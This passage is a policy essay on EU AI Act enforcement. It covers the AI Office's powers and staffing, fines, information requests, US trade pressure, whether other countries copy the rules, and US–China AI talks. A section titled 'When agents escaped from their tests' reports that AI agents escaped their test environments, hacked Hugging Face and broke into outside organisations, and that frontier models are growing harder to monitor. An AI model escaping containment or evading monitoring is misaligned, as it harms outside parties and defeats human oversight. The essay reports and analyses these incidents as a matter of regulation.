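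A company whose AI system falls under national supervision has less room to choose its regulator than under the GDPR. Suppose a Maltese company sells dangerous recruitment software in Spain. The Spanish authority can restrict the software there without waiting for Malta, and it must inform the Commission and the other member states if the problem extends beyond Spain. If none objects within three months, the other states must act against the software too. But some products need a certificate from an approved testing body, and companies can often choose that body from any member state, so a lenient one could attract customers from the whole EU.

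Spain can correct Malta's neglect only if it has a working authority of its own. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single contact point for AI supervision, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. This count is an imperfect measure of how many states have working authorities, because a government can have capable inspectors before it notifies the Commission, or can name an authority that has hardly any staff.

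The delay of the high-risk duties until December 2027 gives the late states more time, but other duties already apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the Act's bans on harmful practices and its rules on labelling AI-generated content among those that national authorities began enforcing in August 2026. The Commission also reminded governments that enforcement depends on giving these authorities enough resources. The ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office share responsibility for this ban, and that people can also enforce it directly in court. Victims in a country with a weak authority can therefore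 sue, if they can afford to.

Competitors can still have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company made the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. It would supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while national authorities would supervise a similar tool that a Portuguese company built on OpenAI's model. Both tools would have to meet the same requirements, but one might get far more attention from its supervisor than the other.

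### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. The European Commission says that in the year before that date it received information from the developers of the most advanced models and discussed with them how to improve their handling of systemic risks.

As Christoph explains, the AI Office's powers are meant to escalate. Under Article 91, it can require a company to provide documents and information, such as its model reports. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel issues an alert about a systemic risk, the Office can test the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts, and request access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases,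 to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company can also avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. This could reduce a danger much faster than years of litigation. But if OpenAI and Google negotiated different commitments for the same weakness, they would have different obligations under the same law. Publishing the commitments would let rivals see whether either company got a better deal.

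Article 101, as the EU adopted it in 2024, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if the provider refuses to give information or access. Mondaq also gives 3% for ignoring a request, but Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover for refusals. If the limit for refusals were lower, a company with something serious to hide might do better to refuse and pay the fine.

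The maximum fine affects large and small developers differently. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, it is €900 million. If breaking the rules saved that developer €100 million, a one-in-nine chance of the maximum fine would cancel the gain. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million. If safety tests cost that developer €20 million, it would save money by skipping them and paying the full fine. The threat of losing the European market would then deter it more than the fine.

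### A small staff for the largest developers

In July 2026 a Commission official said that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts of the safety staff are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that there were more than 40 safety staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

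The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the safety unit, it would have only 76 people. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

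The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. No more than three may come from any one country, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, and the experts serve in a personal capacity. This limits how much a member state could use its nationals to protect a local company.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. If ten companies had such models, a safety team of 38 could assign nearly four people to each. This focus seems a sensible use of scarce staff, but it would leave many smaller providers with little supervision. Equal treatment would then mean similar scrutiny for companies whose models pose similar risks.

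The main advantage of central supervision can also make a staff shortage more harmful. If one national authority lacks staff, regulators elsewhere may still catch the companies it misses. If the AI Office lacks staff, every frontier developer in the EU is less likely to be caught. In the opening example, all of them would then face an expected fine of 20 and none would spend 40 on complying, so competition would be fair but people would be no safer.

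### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies. It almost certainly sent them on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them. Mondaq gives 29 August. That date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports she published that weekend.

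The Commission told AFP that it had written to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later divided them into two groups. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 others had to answer questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model.

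According to Mondaq, the companies in the second group had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks, so a company could not escape attention by staying silent. But the Commission has not published a full list of recipients, so outsiders can't check whether it asked Mistral as many questions as it asked OpenAI.

The training-data summaries show that even a simple duty is hard to apply evenly. In early August, AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries and thought that about 20 more were missing, not counting older models that do not have to comply until 2027. It gave the published summaries an average of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The official template includes a question about which websites a company collected data from, but no provider named them. OpenAI had published a summary for the Luna version of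 GPT-5.6 but not for the Sol version. The lab notes that this could be lawful if Sol is based on Luna and is not significantly different.

A regulator can quickly see that a summary is missing, but needs more judgement to decide whether a vague one is good enough. A company that publishes little may gain an advantage over one that answers every question. AI Accountability Lab assigned its own grades before the requests went out, so they do not show whether the requests improved anything.

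### The wait for Mythos

Before the AI Office gained its new powers, Anthropic gave selected technology and cybersecurity companies a preview of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model without being asked.

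Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported in September that ENISA had received a later version, Mythos 5, three months after selected partners did. The new powers may have helped, but Anthropic had made its offer before they took effect, and ENISA is separate from the AI Office. The Commission may also be partly responsible for the original delay. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether it had ever asked for access to Mythos.

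Britain got access first, although it had no legal power to demand it. Its institute had experienced testers and already worked with developers, and Anthropic may have expected to learn something useful from the tests. Three months is a long time to wait for access to a model that can find weaknesses in hospital or government computers.

The AI Office can now fine a company that refuses access to a model covered by the Act, while British testers still rely on developers to give access voluntarily. But the AI Office needs people who know how to test the models.

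### When agents escaped from their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The same month Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog. A group representing small European technology companies told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

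The response became firmer in the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents, where the EU had been affected, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

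The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. By then it had announced no formal proceeding against either company and no fine under these rules.

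Four months without a fine is not unusual. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces against the largest online platforms. Under that act, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about two years after the case began.

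A formal case would probably depend on the Act's exceptions for research and for development before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

This position would treat equally careless companies differently. If two developers tested dangerous agents behind equally weak barriers and only one agent escaped, the Commission could act against that agent's developer, while the other would have no duty to strengthen its barriers. A better basis for a case, described by Bloomberg's sources, is that the escapes showed a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accepted that argument, the Commission could act against weak barriers before an accident.

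The facts may also help the Commission in OpenAI's case. Stan reports that the models involved included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe at the time, it would have more difficulty relying on an exception for work before release.

It is also unclear whether the Commission is treating all developers alike. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta to the panel, but news reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of the planned cases. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may have been more serious, or the Commission may be questioning the others in private. A public explanation of the choice would help other developers judge what to expect.

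In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results. Until it can, a company that honestly reports a problem may get more attention from the AI Office than one that hides it.

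### Pressure from Washington

Because the leading frontier developers are American, a strict AI Office will often investigate American companies. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". According to Bloomberg, formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen these tensions.

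A trade threat of this kind can weaken enforcement in every member state at once, but in principle a bloc should be better able to resist it than a single country. Suppose that enforcing the AI Act against an American developer is worth €100 million to each of the 27 members, or €2.7 billion in total. A tariff that cost a country €200 million would make it give up if it were acting alone, but tariffs would have to cost the bloc more than €2.7 billion to have the same effect. The EU can also retaliate, and American exporters would find its market hard to replace.

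The costs would not fall evenly, however. If the United States imposed tariffs on cars that cost the bloc €2 billion, €1.5 billion of it borne by Germany, the bloc would still gain from enforcement, but Germany would lose heavily. Germany can't veto a fine, because the Commission decides, but it could press the Commission to settle or wait. The other members could compensate Germany, as in the earlier example of states that host developers, but nothing in the AI Act requires them to.

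Recent disputes are consistent with the idea that size helps a government keep its rules under American pressure. Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and British ministers delayed their AI bill to align with his administration. The EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports that summer but kept its digital laws. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump responded by threatening further trade measures.

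These cases are hard to compare directly. The EU was applying laws that had been in force for years, and a government can shelve a bill more easily than it can stop applying a law. Britain may also have wanted lighter regulation for its own reasons. And the Commission can make concessions that outsiders would barely notice, such as taking an extra year over an investigation or choosing a smaller fine.

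The AI Office is more exposed to pressure over trade than a data protection authority is. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of their governments, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Commissioners who want to protect European carmakers can argue against a fine on an American AI developer before the Commission announces it.

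American pressure may ease now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, as Uuk reports, though Trump remains president. If the Commission did give way on frontier models, member states could do little, because only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Even a government willing to accept American tariffs could not bring the case itself. Under the GDPR, by contrast, France and Germany can object when Ireland proposes a fine they consider too small.

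## Whether countries outside the EU follow or take advantage

Even if the Commission withstands American pressure and enforces the AI Act well, the Act will have limited reach abroad. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and it applies to them mainly through what they sell in Europe. A Chinese developer that serves only Chinese customers has no obligations to the AI Office, and an American developer can keep its best model for internal use. Criminals could still steal either model and use it to attack a European hospital.

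How much this gap matters depends on whether governments outside the EU adopt similar rules or let the EU bear the costs of safety while they compete for the business its rules discourage.

### What an outsider gains by waiting

In the earlier model, each of the 27 members received a safety benefit of 27 under the common rule, paid 10 and kept 17. Suppose a country outside the bloc receives the same benefit without paying. It keeps all 27, so it does better than any member even if it attracts no companies. If it adopted the rule, its benefit would rise to 28, but it would keep only 18 after paying 10. The common rule that stops members from free-riding on one another therefore gives an outsider no reason to adopt it.

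Free-riding describes Canada better than the United States. A country that hosts the leading developers can make itself much safer by regulating them. If American regulation were worth 20 to every country and cost Americans 15, the United States would gain 5 by acting alone, before counting any business lost to China. Regulating would still be worthwhile if that loss were less than 5. Fear of China therefore explains American reluctance better than free-riding does. The federal government used the term in a different sense in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, where it objected to adversaries "free riding on our innovation and investment" (quoted in *AI Governance and Geopolitics*, a 2026 report from the Brussels think tank CERRE).

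Europeans also benefit from tests that others pay for. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a US government testing body has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. If those tests lead a developer to fix a model before selling it in Europe, Europeans get a safer model because of testing that American taxpayers funded.

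A country can also take advantage of the EU's rules more directly. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. A country with looser copyright rules could attract the training while the developer kept selling to Europeans. The Act's safety duties are harder to avoid this way because they apply wherever a model is trained.

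### Laws that look alike

Other governments have followed EU law before. Crum cites California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020 as examples of the GDPR's influence. Governments had a practical reason to match the GDPR, because doing so helped personal data flow between their countries and Europe. They would get no comparable benefit from matching the AI Act, because an American developer, for example, has the same duties in Europe whether or not the United States regulates AI.

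Some governments have proposed AI laws anyway. Fritz and Giardini, who track digital regulation around the world, list Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea among those with comprehensive bills. South Korea's has since become law, while Canada's lapsed. But Fritz and Giardini also compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and found that governments wrote different rules even when they shared principles. More than 30% of China's requirements concerned fairness, compared with 15% of the EU's. Over 40% of the EU's requirements concerned accountability.

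The closest parallels to the EU's frontier duties are in three American states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require developers to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and reduce them, as the EU's Code of Practice does. CSIS's comparison shows where they differ:

| | EU (Act and Code) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
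|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risks to rights and of mass manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. They also reserve "catastrophic" for harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas a single death can count as a serious incident in the EU.

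The EU covers more models too. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply above 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties, and only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A company could therefore build a model that is subject to those EU duties and have no duties under SB 53. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4) and about fifteen more above 10^25. All three were released in 2025, so the list probably misses newer models.

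### Copying or parallel invention

CSIS argues that the American laws and the EU's rules developed at the same time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models while the EU was still negotiating its own rules for them. Most state bills kept that threshold, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark.

Some people were also involved in both the EU and California efforts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, California's failed predecessor to SB 53, and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another working group and co-wrote a report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned. The same few companies lobbied in both places, and their own safety policies already contained many of the measures in these rules.

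If American legislators had copied the EU's AI Act, their laws would probably contain some of its more distinctive features, such as the AI Office's power to designate a dangerous model below the computing threshold. A draft of California's SB 53 included a weaker provision that let the attorney general ask the legislature to cover smaller developers, but legislators dropped it. However, CERRE notes that California's definitions of foundation and frontier models parallel the AI Act's two classes of general-purpose model, so the drafters may have borrowed a little.

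CSIS has a reason to play down European influence, since it wants a federal law based on the state laws and tells officials not to see them as imports from the EU. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote its analysis, now advises a political group in the European Parliament, which might incline her the other way. The evidence in the analysis about where the ideas came from is persuasive, but the AI Act may have helped the state laws without serving as their template. A developer that already has to write a safety framework for the AI Office has less reason to oppose a similar duty in California.

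US states more clearly copied one another. New York first passed a bill similar to California's SB 1047, then rewrote it to match California's SB 53, and a Massachusetts bill now follows the same pattern.

California did not wait for a common rule, although in the free-riding model a state regulates alone only if its own benefit exceeds its costs and the business it loses. The most likely reason is that the final law cost developers little to follow. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the governor vetoed it in 2024 after technology companies warned that it would hurt California in the innovation race. New York removed a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. The final laws in both states mostly required what leading developers already did. Illinois is a partial exception because its law requires outside evaluators,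 which California and New York had both considered and rejected.

### Why others may hold back

The Trump administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But Congress has resisted, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

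Anthropic's Mythos made the White House more concerned about safety. After the model's restricted release in April 2026, the administration considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

That same month, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. It contains the same core duties as the state laws and would override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it, it would give the United States its own common rule and also stop cautious states from going further.

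Colorado adopted an approach similar to the EU's but did not keep it. In 2024 the state passed a law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring or lending, to manage the risk of discrimination. The federal government and the industry objected, and Colorado delayed the law. In May 2026 legislators removed its risk-management and impact-assessment duties. The EU postponed its own high-risk duties two months later.

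Britain still has no frontier AI bill, and CERRE groups it with Canada, Japan and Singapore as "middle powers" that mostly rely on guidelines and existing law. CERRE says these governments doubt that they can control powerful foreign developers and fear that strict rules would mainly hold back their own smaller firms. Britain could copy the EU and regulate every model sold there, but a developer might choose not to sell in such a small market. A middle power may therefore want a stricter rule but find it too risky to adopt one alone, which looks the same as free-riding from outside.

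Lancieri and his co-authors give a more general reason to expect little imitation. They argue that whether one jurisdiction's rules spread depends on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies save by selling one product everywhere. When the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple changed its iPhones worldwide, and no other government cared enough about the old port to object. With AI, governments see technological leadership as a national security matter and may accept worse or more expensive models to keep control of the technology. Lancieri and his co-authors think countries have too much at stake to let foreigners set the rules, so they predict a fragmented system with occasional cooperation rather than full harmonisation or a Brussels effect.

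The federal government's behaviour fits this prediction well, but California's and New York's does not, because both states regulated against Washington's wishes and ended up with duties similar to Europe's. The article also suggested that the United States and Europe might harmonise some rules, which would make isolation more damaging for China. By late 2026 Washington was instead discussing AI safety with China while threatening the EU over its digital laws.

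### Learning from one another

Crum offers a third view, which he calls experimentalist governance. Governments face the same new technology and do not know which rules will work, so each tries its own approach, watches the results elsewhere and borrows what seems useful. Their rules may become more alike, but no single government leads, and differences can remain where circumstances differ.

He thinks the AI Act suits this process because it requires developers to assess risks without specifying how, and leaves the details to codes and standards written with outside experts. Another government would find it hard to copy such an open-ended law in full, but the EU can revise its own practice as it learns.

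The American states' mixture of similar and different duties fits Crum's account, but so would almost any mixture, which makes the account hard to test. Developers' objections explain most of the changes to the states' bills, so the states seem to have learned mainly which duties industry would tolerate. It would be better evidence if a regulator changed a rule because another country's incident reports showed that the rule had failed.

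Learning from other governments can lower the cost of regulation without removing the reason to free-ride. Suppose California's experience cuts another government's cost from 10 to 6. If that government gains only 1 from its own regulation, it will still prefer to do nothing. It may also delay its own experiments, because it can learn from other governments' experiments without paying for them.

### How the rule could be widened

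Under mutual recognition, two governments would each treat compliance with the other's law as compliance with their own. The EU and at least one American state could begin with incident reports. A developer that suffers a serious cybersecurity breach might have to report it within 72 hours in New York, five days in the EU and 15 days in California. If all three accepted the same report, the developer's engineers could spend more time fixing the problem. Fritz and Giardini favour a looser version, in which governments keep their own rules but make it easier for a company to reuse its compliance work elsewhere. Singapore and the United States have already published a guide showing how their voluntary frameworks correspond.

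Either side could enforce mutual recognition by ending it. But if the EU accepted SB 53 as fully equivalent to its own rules, a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations could avoid the systemic-risk duties, because SB 53 does not cover models trained with so few. The EU would therefore have to recognise individual duties rather than the whole law. Even then, recognition would only help companies that already face two sets of rules, and would give a government with no rules little reason to adopt any.

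Conditions on market access are stronger because no foreign government has to agree to them. The EU already makes developers comply with its rules before they sell a model there. It could also require them to test the models they keep for internal research in other countries, but that would give them more reason to leave the EU market. For example, a developer that earned €300 million a year in the EU would leave if the extra tests cost it €400 million a year. If Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, where it earned another €200 million, imposed the same condition, it would lose €500 million by leaving and would probably comply.

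CERRE recommends an alliance of roughly this kind, though with moderate rather than strict regulation. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters. According to CERRE's report, the EU and the middle powers already agree closely enough on substance, although only the EU has passed a comprehensive law. That difference is decisive for a level playing field, because a developer that ignores British guidelines can still sell in Britain. Britain would therefore have to pass the law that its ministers have been postponing.

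The EU could also reward governments that regulate by requiring less paperwork for models from countries with equivalent safety laws, just as it reduces the carbon border levy for producers that have paid a carbon price at home. This would give other governments a practical reason to follow the AI Act, as many had with the GDPR.

The EU's threat to deny market access is weaker when Europeans need the product. Washington can also threaten to cut off supply, as it showed with its export controls on Mythos and Fable. Openly released models are hard to exclude because people can download them from servers abroad. China's president, Xi Jinping, has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

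A wider agreement would close more of these gaps, but it would need both the United States and China. Because no court could enforce the agreement, it would also need a way to detect cheating and a penalty that neither government could ignore. Lancieri and his co-authors think broad harmonisation would require a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity enough to justify safeguards like those for nuclear weapons.

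### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI and was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that they would use the channel to alert each other to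 serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

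The White House accord that six American firms signed in September is voluntary, and deals with companies instead of governments. Neither arrangement has the main features of a binding common rule:

| | EU AI Act | US–China dialogue | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer that sells in the EU | Two governments | Six American companies |
| What they must do | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents | No duties for developers announced | Keep safety controls and accept audits |
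| Penalty for breaking it | Fines, or removal from the market | None announced | No legal penalty |

The accord comes closer to regulating what developers do, but signatories can abandon their promises if they fall behind, and Chinese developers never made any. Both of the countries that matter most take part in the dialogue, but so far neither has committed through it to regulate its developers.

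An alert channel could still help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because a quick explanation might keep officials from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. Sharing test methods could also help if each government were willing to regulate but feared that the other would not, since a credible assurance might then be enough for both to act.

However, both governments still seem to want to lead in AI. Bessent told CNBC that American developers had to keep their advantage because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents were due to meet again in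 mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.
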